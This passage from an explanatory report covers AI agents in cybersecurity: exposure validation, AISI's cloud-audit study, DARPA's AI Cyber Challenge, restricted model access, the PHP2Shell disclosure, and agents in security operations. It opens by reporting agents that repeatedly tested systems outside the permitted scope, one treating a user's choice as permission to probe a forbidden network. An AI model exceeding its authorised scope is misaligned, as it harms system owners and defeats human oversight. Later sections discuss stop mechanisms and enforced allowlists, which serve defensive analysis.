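Staying within scope was a bigger problem than in the ARTEMIS study. The agent working alone tried 73 times to test systems outside the permitted scope. Fifteen of the 20 participants with AI went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the 20 without it. In one case, a person chose an option the agent had proposed, and the agent treated the choice as permission to test a forbidden network. Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the scope through network controls, because neither written instructions nor human monitoring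 reliably kept the agents within it.

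## Autonomous exposure validation: proving which weaknesses can be exploited

The best human tester at Stanford reported 13 weaknesses. A vulnerability scanner, a program that checks systems against lists of known flaws and unsafe settings, can report thousands on a large network. Scanners often infer a flaw from a program's version number, without checking whether the company uses the faulty part or whether an attacker could reach it. Someone then has to decide which of the reported weaknesses to repair first.

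Publicly disclosed flaws get a number in a catalogue called CVE, and the US standards agency, NIST, used to try to analyse every entry. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff analysed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025 but still fell behind. In April 2026 the agency began analysing only entries that met certain criteria. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites a forecast of about 66,000 new entries for 2026 and gives AI-assisted discovery as one reason for the rise.

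Organisations are falling behind on repairs, even for vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. The US government keeps a list of these. According to Verizon's 2026 breach report, as summarised by Information Security Buzz, organisations fully repaired 26% of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair time rose from 32 days to 43.

Exposure validation shortens the list of weaknesses by trying to exploit them. AI agents make it practical to do this often because they can adapt each attempt to the system they are testing.

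### The validation cycle

Suppose a scanner reports a serious known flaw in the program that runs a hospital's appointment server. Validating it takes seven steps.

1. Agree the scope. The hospital permits tests of the appointment server at night and excludes the equipment that monitors patients.
2. Map the assets. The agent lists the systems it can reach and what they are connected to.
3. Choose candidates. The server holds patients' names and is reachable from the staff network, so it goes near the top.
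4. Attempt a safe proof. The hospital puts a harmless marker file on the server. The agent tries to read that file and stops if it succeeds, without opening any patient's record.
5. Record the evidence. The agent saves the server's responses and the exact steps, so that someone else can repeat them.
6. Repair. Staff update the program and check that appointments still work.
7. Retest. The same steps should now fail.

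*Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, counts a finding as confirmed only after an evaluator reproduces it without relying on the agent's account or, if repeating it would be unsafe, checks evidence preserved from the first attempt. Agreement from a second model inside the same product doesn't count. For its higher grades, the standard also requires testers to measure coverage against a list of systems that the agent did not compile alone. Otherwise an agent that discovered 60 of a hospital's 100 servers and tested all 60 could claim full coverage. Employees of Terra Security, which sells autonomous testing, led the writing of the standard.

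Exposure validation overlaps with three older methods, and many companies use several of them.

| Method | What it does | What a result means | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Compares systems with lists of known flaws and unsafe settings | A weakness may be present | Usually doesn't attempt to exploit it |
| Scripted attack simulation | Replays fixed versions of known attacks | The defences did or didn't block or notice that attack | Covers only what is in the scripts |
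| Yearly penetration test | People look for ways in, usually for a week or two | The testers got in by a particular route | Goes out of date when the systems change |
| Exposure validation by agents | Repeatedly tries to exploit likely weaknesses and adapts to what it finds | The agent could or couldn't exploit the weakness | Results vary between runs |

The boundary between autonomous exposure validation and penetration testing is already blurred. In *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, Pogorelec (2026) cites research by CREST, an industry body for security testers, on providers of threat-led tests, which imitate real attackers. It found that 81% of these providers use AI for more than experiments, though with limited autonomy.

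### AISI's test of its own cloud system

AISI, whose ranges measure how well models attack simulated companies, also tried the method on its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which AISI published in July 2026, describes a two-week search for unsafe settings. The team worked on a staging copy, a separate installation with no real data, but everything it found also applied to the platform that researchers use.

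The team assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine and wanted to reach other people's data, gain broader permissions or steal credentials. They tried three methods. In the first, a commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's source code. In the second, an autonomous agent explored the running copy from a researcher's account. In the third, a security researcher worked with a coding agent, approving each action and following the best leads by hand.

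Both methods that used the running system found a serious misconfiguration. An ordinary user could chain five steps to reach other users' work and data without any action by the victims. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it using under £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

Having a model read the source code produced the most reports rated high or critical, but many overstated the danger. Engineers found that some described deliberate design choices. Others described weaknesses that a protection elsewhere in the code already covered, which the model had not checked. In some cases a second model filtered the reports first, but engineers still had to compare them with the code and the running system. This work required the most experienced people, so reading the source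 code took the most staff time even though it was the easiest method to start.

The token bill is therefore a poor guide to the full cost. If three engineers, each costing £400 a day, had spent all ten working days on the project, their time would have cost £12,000, at least 12 times the price of the tokens. AISI has not published the actual hours.

Every model AISI tried found something worth fixing. The most capable ones chained several flaws, and different models suited different methods. But AISI did not name the models or publish their scores, so a company can't use the study to choose between them. It also isn't clear how many attempts the £150 model would need to find the path again.

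AISI fixed the five-step path and the other critical flaws, which involved access controls, infrastructure settings and the software supply chain. The copy had the same monitoring as the real platform, so the exercise also tested AISI's alerts. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged repeated attempts to take on other credentials and some unexpected traffic.

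The study is good evidence that a cheap model run can find a serious attack path that specialists had overlooked in their own system. It had no comparison group of human testers or conventional scanners, so it can't show that agents were the best way to find these flaws.

A larger government trial also had too few reviewers. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that teams from nine UK government organisations scanned public code for a month and identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Other protections already made some of them harmless. The teams fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Agents flagged possible weaknesses far faster than people could check them, and each real one still had to go through the ordinary repair process.

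The trial's organisers concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it. In the Stanford test, by contrast, the model mattered at least as much as the harness. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that examines code in small, prepared stages has less to keep track of than one that runs a long attack.

### What a confirmation is worth

Suppose a company's scanner produces 1,000 findings, of which 50 are exploitable. An agent confirms 80% of those 50 and wrongly confirms 2% of the other 950.

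| | Exploitable | Not exploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent confirms | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Agent doesn't confirm | 10 | 931 | 941 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The security team now has 59 findings to examine first. At an hour each, these would take one person about a week and a half, compared with half a year for the full list. If the team picked 59 findings at random, it would expect only three to be exploitable.

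The agent's precision, the share of its confirmations that are right, is 40 of 59, or 68%. Its recall, the share of the real weaknesses that it confirms, is 40 of 50, or 80%.

A 2% error rate across 950 harmless findings produces about 19 false confirmations. Cutting the rate to 0.5% would leave about five and raise precision to 89%. Instead improving the agent's success on real weaknesses from 80% to 90% would raise precision only to 70%.

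Precision also depends on what share of a network's findings are exploitable. If 200 of the 1,000 findings were exploitable, the same agent would confirm 160 real weaknesses and 16 false ones, a precision of 91%. A product may therefore have much lower precision on a well-kept company network than on a deliberately vulnerable test site.

The 941 unconfirmed findings are lower priorities, but the company can't assume they are safe and delete them. About ten of them, or one in 94, are exploitable, and an attacker with a better model or a larger token budget might succeed where the agent failed.

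### The Ethiack protocol

A company rarely knows how many exploitable weaknesses it has, so it can't work out an agent's recall on its own network. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure recall on test applications. Five of the six authors work for Ethiack, which sells automated penetration testing. The team compared other organisations' systems and released its code and answer key, so others can check the scoring. Ethiack still has an interest in which qualities buyers learn to value.

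Conde and colleagues evaluate an agent by counting the valid weaknesses it reports, whereas capture-the-flag exercises check only whether it reached one goal. Security researchers list the known weaknesses in each application. A language model then compares each of the agent's reports with that list, and a matching algorithm pairs each weakness with at most one report, so three descriptions of the same weakness count once. When Conde and colleagues checked the method on 50 reports that people had already judged, the model they chose made about one mistake.

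Some reports that match nothing on the list describe real flaws that the researchers missed. The protocol therefore has experts regularly review unmatched reports and add any real flaws to the list, so that agents do not lose marks for finding them.

The researchers tried the protocol on three deliberately vulnerable web applications with 108 known flaws. They tested Claude Code with one model, and the open-source harnesses Strix and PentAGI with four models each. They ran every combination of tool and model three times on each application. Each run started afresh, with only the application's address and a general instruction to find and exploit weaknesses.

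No combination found everything in a single run. Claude Code had the best overall score and was the cheapest and fastest. Its precision was 81%, compared with about 95% for Strix using the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, but Strix's recall was 19 percentage points lower. A small company that wants to find as much as possible might choose Claude Code, while a company with thousands of applications and few reviewers might prefer Strix.

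Combining the three runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix with Sonnet, because each run found different flaws, and its precision stayed fairly high. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false reports that its precision dropped sharply.

The example of 1,000 findings shows how this happens. The table assumes that the agent makes three independent attempts at every finding.

| Rule for confirming a finding | Real confirmations | False confirmations | Precision |
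|---|---|---|---|
| One run only | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Any of three runs | About 50 | 56 | 47% |
| At least two of three runs | 45 | 1 | 98% |

The last row is too optimistic for real agents, which tend to repeat their mistakes. An agent that misreads a login page once will probably misread it again. But the table shows why a seller should have to disclose how it combined the results of its runs. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard requires testers to set the number of runs and the combining rule before they start, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

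In the second half of a run on one application, Claude Code's false reports climbed while its real discoveries levelled off, so stopping earlier would have saved money and reviewers' time.

The experiments demonstrate the protocol but don't establish which product is best. Three runs is a small sample, and because the applications are public, the models may have seen descriptions of the applications' flaws in training. The protocol also doesn't yet measure whether an agent avoids destructive actions, which a buyer would need to know before using the agent on a live system.

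### Fixed scripts and free-ranging agents

A fixed test script does the same thing every time, so if it succeeded in March and fails in April, the system has probably changed. An agent may take a different route in April, so its failure could mean either that staff repaired the weakness or that the agent didn't find it again. An agent with 80% recall would miss an unrepaired weakness in one retest out of five.

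Scripts cover only the situations their authors foresaw. VanTyler (2026), in *The Growth of Vulnerability Management*, gives the example of an unusual login page, where a standard tool generally stops but an agent can try something else. The article promotes the testing company XBOW, but AISI's experience supports the general point. AISI's five-step path depended on how the parts of one system fitted together, so a general-purpose script would probably not have contained it.

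Agent exploration and fixed tests work well together because every weakness an agent proves exploitable can become a fixed test that runs after the repair and after each later change to the system. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's standard, testers must retest by repeating the recorded steps, and an agent's failure to rediscover a weakness doesn't count as proof of repair.

Scripts also remain better for checking defences, because a security team testing a new alarm rule needs to run the same attack before and after the change.

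### What sellers claim

Sellers make much larger claims than these studies support. Huseyin Can Yuceel of Picus Security, which sells validation software, writes in The Hacker News that agents can reduce the work on a new threat from days to minutes, including finding the affected systems, testing them and deciding what to repair. He gives no measurements. Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) also gives no data for its claim that agents can cut the cost of sorting each vulnerability by as much as 80%.

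A saving of that size is possible when an agent proves its findings. In the example above, the team's first list shrank by 94%. But AISI's code review had the opposite result, because unproved reports took up its best engineers' time. The saving depends on how many of the agent's reports people still have to investigate, and sellers could easily publish that number.

Yuceel argues more convincingly that agents need data on which systems a company has, what those systems are connected to and which protections work. AISI's false alarms included cases where the model had overlooked a protection, so better information might have prevented some of them.

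Horizon3, which advertises safe tests using real-world attacks, announced a $250 million funding round that valued it at $2 billion, three times its previous valuation. The round is evidence that investors expect sales, but it doesn't show whether the tests are accurate or safe. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to ask first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

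### Testing live systems

AISI avoided most of the danger by testing on a copy. Many companies have no accurate copy of their systems, particularly of the old servers and supplier connections where weaknesses accumulate. Testing the real systems puts services and data at risk, which is why the Stanford researchers watched every agent. It can also expose private records.

OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), from a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, requires a check before each action that the target is in scope, and an allowlist of permitted actions that is enforced outside the model. Written instructions are a weak substitute, since agents in Yu and colleagues' study strayed out of scope despite them. The Cloud Security Alliance's best practices instead recommend blocking destructive commands. A blocklist is easier to write but, unlike an allowlist,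 doesn't stop actions that nobody anticipated.

Limits on speed and volume also matter, because a permitted action can bring down an old server if an agent repeats it a thousand times a minute.

Tests need separate rules for data because an agent normally sends whatever it reads to the model's supplier. A successful test could therefore send patients' records or working passwords to another company. The Cloud Security Alliance advises testers to mask personal data in prompts, logs and reports. Its standard also requires them to declare in advance what the agent may collect, transmit and keep. The UK government trial reduced this problem by scanning only code already public.

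Somebody must also be able to stop the test. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard puts the stop mechanism outside the agent's control, sets a maximum reaction time and requires an evaluator to try it. The reaction time matters because an agent making five requests a second would make another 300 if the stop took a minute. The agent must also suspend its attack if its supervisors lose their connection or logging fails.

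Human sign-off works best when few decisions need it. OWASP requires a human decision before any irreversible action, and a safe default if nobody answers in time. If 1% of an agent's 2,000 actions are irreversible, a person has 20 decisions to make and can give each one proper attention.

When the test ends, the testers have to remove any accounts, sessions or other access that the agent created, or they leave a way in for intruders. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard requires testers to record each account, session or other means of access and what happened to it. They must also declare whether the company's security operations centre knows about the test, and whom the centre can call to check whether suspicious activity is part of it.

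A seller's statement that it follows these rules is not yet strong assurance. OWASP's standard, *APTS*, has 173 requirements, 72 of them at the basic level, but it has no certification body and lets sellers assess themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's standard came out in November 2026, before the documents that evaluators need existed, so nobody could be certified under it at the time. Even when certification becomes possible, it will cover the quality of a product's evidence, not its safety. Buyers will have to check an agent's limits and stop mechanism themselves, preferably on a copy of the system, before they let it test anything people depend on.

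## Finding and repairing flaws in software before attackers use them

Exposure validation protects one organisation at a time and mostly tests for catalogued flaws. Coding agents can also search a program's source code for unreported vulnerabilities. Repairing the program can protect everyone who installs the new version.

### How an agent audits a program

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to audit a garden centre's invoicing program. The agent reads the code and finds that the invoice page checks whether the visitor has logged in, but not whether the invoice belongs to that visitor. This is only a suspected flaw so far, since another part of the program might check who owns the invoice.

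The agent starts a private copy of the program with two invented customers, logs in as one and requests the other's invoice. The invoice appears, which confirms the flaw. The agent adds the missing check, repeats the request and is refused. It runs the program's 340 existing tests, and one fails because accounts staff can no longer open customers' invoices. The agent changes the check to let them through, and all 340 tests pass. It saves the request for the other customer's invoice as a new test, in case a later edit brings the flaw back, and sends the repair to the developer for review.

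The developer can rerun that request in seconds and see whether the invoice appears. Checking a written opinion that the program "may expose invoices" would take much longer, because somebody would have to read the code and look for protections elsewhere. Models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so good prose doesn't show that a report is correct. AISI's engineers had this problem with the unproved reports from their code review.

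Tests have limits too. The garden centre's order history might have the same flaw on a page that no test covers. A crash in an unusual version of a program may not matter for the version people run. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) complains about reports from automated tools that ran the programming language PHP in ways no working website does.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

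The first large public measurement of this work was the AI Cyber Challenge, in which DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked teams to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, describes the August 2025 final as the largest evaluation of its kind. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java programs in which the organisers had planted flaws.

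The systems earned points for finding a vulnerability, proving that it existed and repairing it correctly (Trail of Bits, 2025). Speed and accuracy also counted. Team Atlanta, a group of engineers from Samsung Research and three universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits, a security company, came second and won $3 million.

Together the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per repair, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and produced 11 repairs, all in Java.

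The published success rates vary because they use different totals. The 43 repairs are 61% of the 70 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 flaws that the systems found. DARPA's website gives a rate of 68%, which matches a total of 63, the number of challenges reported in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, by the US health research agency ARPA-H. All these rates combine the results of seven systems, so a company that bought only one should have expected a lower rate.

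DARPA put the cost per task at about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But $152 is the cost per scored success, and a proof and a repair for the same flaw could count as two successes. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Dividing the same sum by the 54 distinct flaws they repaired, planted and real, gives about $6,600 per flaw. This is a fairer comparison with a bounty, though it leaves out the two years the teams spent building their systems.

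DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million for using their systems on critical software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

A general-purpose model soon found more flaws than these specialised systems. When Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody knows how many it missed. DARPA's final is still useful because the organisers knew where most of the flaws were and could count the failures.

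### Who gets the strongest models

In April, Anthropic gave defenders first access to its Mythos Preview model through a programme called Project Glasswing, and did not release the model to the public. It said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The programme's 11 other founding members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several companies that sell security products. About 50 partners were using the model by late May, and the programme later added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

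OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and now offers this kind of access under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes an approach that relies more on verifying users' identities than on restricting what the models can do. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests from vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

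Individuals join OpenAI's cybersecurity program by verifying their identity, companies apply for their teams, and users who provide more proof that they are defenders can request higher levels of access, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The highest level, Daybreak Red, is for approved defenders who look for vulnerabilities and test whether they are exploitable. The program's original terms ban stealing data, making or spreading malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

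Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Far fewer had led to repairs. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects, which had repaired 97 of them (6%). For high- and critical-severity flaws alone, a news report reposted on longform.social gives 75 repairs out of 530 (14%).

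If the two counts cover the same set of reports, maintainers repaired only 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws, or 2%. They were apparently repairing the more dangerous ones first. The programme was also only six weeks old, so many maintainers had received their reports recently. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. Anthropic now describes verification, disclosure and repair as the bottleneck, and said in a later post that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

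Outsiders have had trouble checking these results. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of repairs "weird" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. The security company VulnCheck examined the project's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies. The ledger had received only two bulk updates, so its dates don't reliably show when Anthropic revealed a finding. VulnCheck still considers such tools very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

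### The argument over restricted access

Restricting access is meant to give defenders a head start. If they get a model several months before attackers have anything similar, they can find and repair the flaws that the attackers' model would have found. Anthropic also warns that other developers may release equally capable models without safeguards, which would make attacks more frequent and less predictable.

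Defenders' head start is probably short. Open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. The delay would not have protected users from a flaw that Anthropic reported in May if maintainers still hadn't repaired it in November. A repair is also of little use until users install it.

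The policy also excludes defenders who lack the right contacts. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites, yet Daubois, a member of its security team, writes that access to Mythos came "mostly through connections" at Alpha-Omega, a group that supports open-source security. A less prominent project might have had no such connections. OpenAI's identity checks offer a clearer route to access, but they may not suit a volunteer who works under a pseudonym.

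Private companies also decide who counts as a defender. In Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to some large security firms and not to their competitors, which could give those firms a commercial advantage as well as serve the public. A government might choose more fairly, but probably more slowly, and the companies would still control the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both involved public bodies to some extent. OpenAI gave AISI and its US counterpart access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its capabilities and safeguards.

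Giving more people access makes it easier for an attacker to pass as a defender. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that identity checks won't prevent all misuse and that OpenAI also relies on other safeguards.

The two sides disagree partly about whether Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier denies that it was. If he is right, the restriction gave defenders hardly any head start and only made the model look more exceptional. Anthropic's position depends on Mythos being better, and AISI's range tests offered some support for this in April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Restricting a model for a few months seems reasonable if it is clearly ahead and maintainers of widely used software can get access without personal connections. The restriction becomes much harder to justify once attackers can download a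 similar model.

### How PHP2Shell came to light

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, tested these arrangements. They could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws were in memory management and error handling, which nearly every request to a PHP site involves.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024. The foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of the language's development, had arranged PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing a problem from that audit, a developer noticed signs of another. Nobody could find a practical way to exploit it. Each possible repair risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash websites or forcing changes on many separately developed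 extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

Earlier in 2026 the foundation had PHP scanned with Mythos, but it says later reports made the danger clear. On 30 July the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August it reported a way to run code on a server by exploiting the same underlying cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August.

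PHP's developers already suspected that an attacker could use the flaw, but they lacked proof. Once they had proof, they made the repair their top priority, and it was ready 71 days after Calif's report.

Two teams had reported the same flaw on the same day and a third within two weeks, so attackers with similar tools might soon find it too. This was a reason to keep the period of secrecy short, but the developers also needed time to choose a safe repair and prepare it for release. They gave the repair in advance to companies that distribute PHP, under an embargo (an agreement to keep it secret until a set time), and planned to publish it on 22 October.

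### The October emergency

The embargo broke down in the final days.

- 17 October: one of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist to attract and record attacks, received an attempt to exploit the flaws. It came through an anonymising network, and Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of them, according to a statement quoted by Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*.
- 20 October: at about 15:00 UTC the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies kept spreading after the original had gone.
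- 21 October: the software supplier Chainguard released the repair before the agreed time. PHP's developers published theirs at 14:00 UTC, a day earlier than planned. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites.
- 22 October: the internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempted attacks. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. Japanese banks and airlines had taken services offline.
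- 24 October: decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, recorded attacks that worked.
- 26 October: there were still no reports of widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

For 23 hours, from when the catalogue numbers appeared until the release, attackers knew PHP had a serious flaw and most users had no patch to install. Several people contributed to the leak. One was a forum user who did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

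Chainguard deliberately released the repair early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this, but Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are unsound. Amazon's records partly support Lorenc, because somebody had tried to exploit the flaws days earlier and others tried in the hours before the official release. But Amazon could not say whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system. The early release protected Chainguard's customers but put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers could study the repair while most users were still waiting for it.

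### Few confirmed break-ins

The number of attempts did not reliably indicate the damage. By the morning of 26 October, decoys and sensors run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. Karimi's decoys had recorded 35 successful attacks, but Karimi had set them up to make the attack easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

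The flaws proved hard to exploit reliably. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said officials had expected attackers to move much faster. According to one explanation Tsai links to, the attack works on a quiet test machine but often fails on a busy server, where other visitors' requests keep changing the conditions it depends on. However, Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, said the company had an unpublished attack that worked on ordinary servers under load.

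Reports of successful attacks on real organisations soon followed. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) says that the security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations by 29 October. Another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign that had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The first serious break-ins may therefore have happened before 26 October, when news reports described none.

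Dream found that the attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Claude Code. The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 by location and version, and broke into 24 of those. At 22 of them, the attacker only left a way back in. The attacker went further at the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation connected to the US government. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on Dream's report. Marcus Hutchins, an analyst who had followed the attacks closely, thought the report described a known Chinese group.

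On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The precautions may have prevented some attacks, but they can't fully explain the limited damage, because many servers never got the repair. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might not receive it, since PHP's developers no longer update versions older than 8.2. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers would have had plenty of unprotected targets.

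The precautions were still defensible. In July 2026, attack code appeared publicly within hours of researchers disclosing a serious flaw in WordPress, which runs on PHP, according to Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress*. In October, nobody could be sure that PHP2Shell would be different. But taking a bank's services offline for a day is expensive, and the case for doing it weakened as evidence grew that the attack was unreliable.

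### The patch race

Publishing a repair lets anyone compare the old code with the new, and the changed lines often show where the flaw was. Attackers then try to build a working attack before users install the repair. Coding agents can speed up the comparison, the testing and the many failed attempts along the way. Installing the repair takes companies time because they have to find every affected system, check that the new version doesn't break anything and often schedule a restart.

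Attackers' times for PHP2Shell depend on what counts as exploitation.

| Event | Timing |
|---|---|
| First recorded attempt | Four days before the repair came out |
| Attack built by researchers at the startup Tolmo | Less than a day's work |
| Break-ins that Dream reported | Mostly two to three days after the repair came out |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) uses the earliest date, but that was an attempt on a decoy and may have been only a failed experiment. The two to three days before the reported break-ins are more useful for planning.

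Organisations usually take much longer than that. Verizon's report found that the median time to install a repair was 43 days. If organisations install repairs at a steady rate, 97% are still exposed after two days. To reduce that to less than 10%, half would have to install the repair within about 14 hours. The NCSC's advice to update within hours is therefore sensible for the most dangerous flaws, though few organisations could follow it for every flaw.

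Central control makes a large difference to patching. The web hosting company DreamHost updated its whole network by 22 October, which protected many customers who did nothing themselves. The firewalls in Dream's report are harder to patch because PHP is built into them. Their owners may not know it is there, and usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

If a repair is incomplete, defenders may have to patch the software again before attackers exploit the remaining flaw. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities on 19 November, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell repair was incomplete. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another related flaw. A company that had updated promptly in October had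 to update again within five weeks.

The people who fix vulnerabilities also have more reports to read. Between 1 July and 14 October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every vulnerability published. Volunteers do some of the checking, and the team still had a backlog. If each of the 121 published and closed cases took four hours to check, the work would have taken about 32 hours a week.

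Daubois blames AI tools for making reports much easier to write. A false report of a crash can take as long to rule out as a real one takes to confirm, so the team loses time while the sender saves it. The team now uses Daybreak Red to test whether reported attacks work and to group reports with the same cause, but a person still tries to reproduce every problem and writes or reviews every repair.

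Agents could take over more of this work if each report came with a reproducible failure and a tested repair. They would help less with a decision like the one that held up PHP's developers in 2024, when every repair they were considering would have caused problems for some users. Tests could have shown what each repair would break, but the developers would still have had to decide which users would face problems. PHP's security team has since begun moving from consensus to majority decisions, so that one disagreement is less likely to delay a repair for months.

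## AI agents in security operations: investigating alerts and containing intrusions

A security operations centre is responsible for catching intruders who get into an organisation's systems. Patching can't keep them all out, because many systems never get the patches they need and some intruders log in with stolen passwords. The centre's staff spend much of their time investigating alerts that turn out to be harmless, and AI agents have begun to take over some of this work.

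### One alert, with and without an agent

Suppose an architecture firm's monitoring software reports at 2:10 a.m. that a machine in the office has contacted an internet address linked to malware. An analyst working alone goes through six steps.

1. Collect context. The analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the network logs for the machine that contacted it, and finds from other records that it is a junior architect's laptop.
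2. Form an explanation. The laptop may be infected, or a drawing program may be downloading an update from a rented server that criminals once used.
3. Query the logs. An update would probably show up on other laptops too. An infection might come with attempts to log in elsewhere.
4. Judge severity. No other laptop has contacted the address, and this one has failed eleven times to log in to the file server. The architect's account can open every client's plans.
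5. Recommend or take action. The analyst asks the duty manager for permission to cut the laptop off from the network.
6. Write the record, so that the next shift can see what happened and why.

An agent can follow the same steps if it has access to the same systems. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one built during 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The researchers noticed that analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one system into the next and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time deciding whether an alert was real. Their agent does the lookups and drafts the report, and a person makes the decision. The agent can only read data, so a bad run wastes time but doesn't alter any systems.

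Once an agent can also act, the cost of a mistake depends on how easily someone can reverse the action.

| Action | Reversible? | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs or look up an address | Nothing to reverse | A few wasted minutes |
| Block an outside address | Yes, within minutes | Staff lose access to a website or service |
| Cut a laptop off from the network | Yes, within minutes | One person can't work |
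| Disable an account | Yes, but automated jobs that use it may already have failed | A person or a service stops |
| Replace a password or key | No | Programs that still use the old one stop working |
| Shut a machine down | Only partly, because evidence in its memory disappears | Investigators lose traces of the intruder |
| Wipe a machine | No | The company loses files and evidence |
| Close the alert as harmless | In principle, but usually nobody looks at it again | A real intruder carries on |

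Closing an alert looks like the safest action in the table, but it can be the most harmful.

### Studies with human analysts

Three studies have measured how analysts work with an agent. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) describes a comparison using an agent from Dropzone AI. The third is the field study by Banstola and colleagues.

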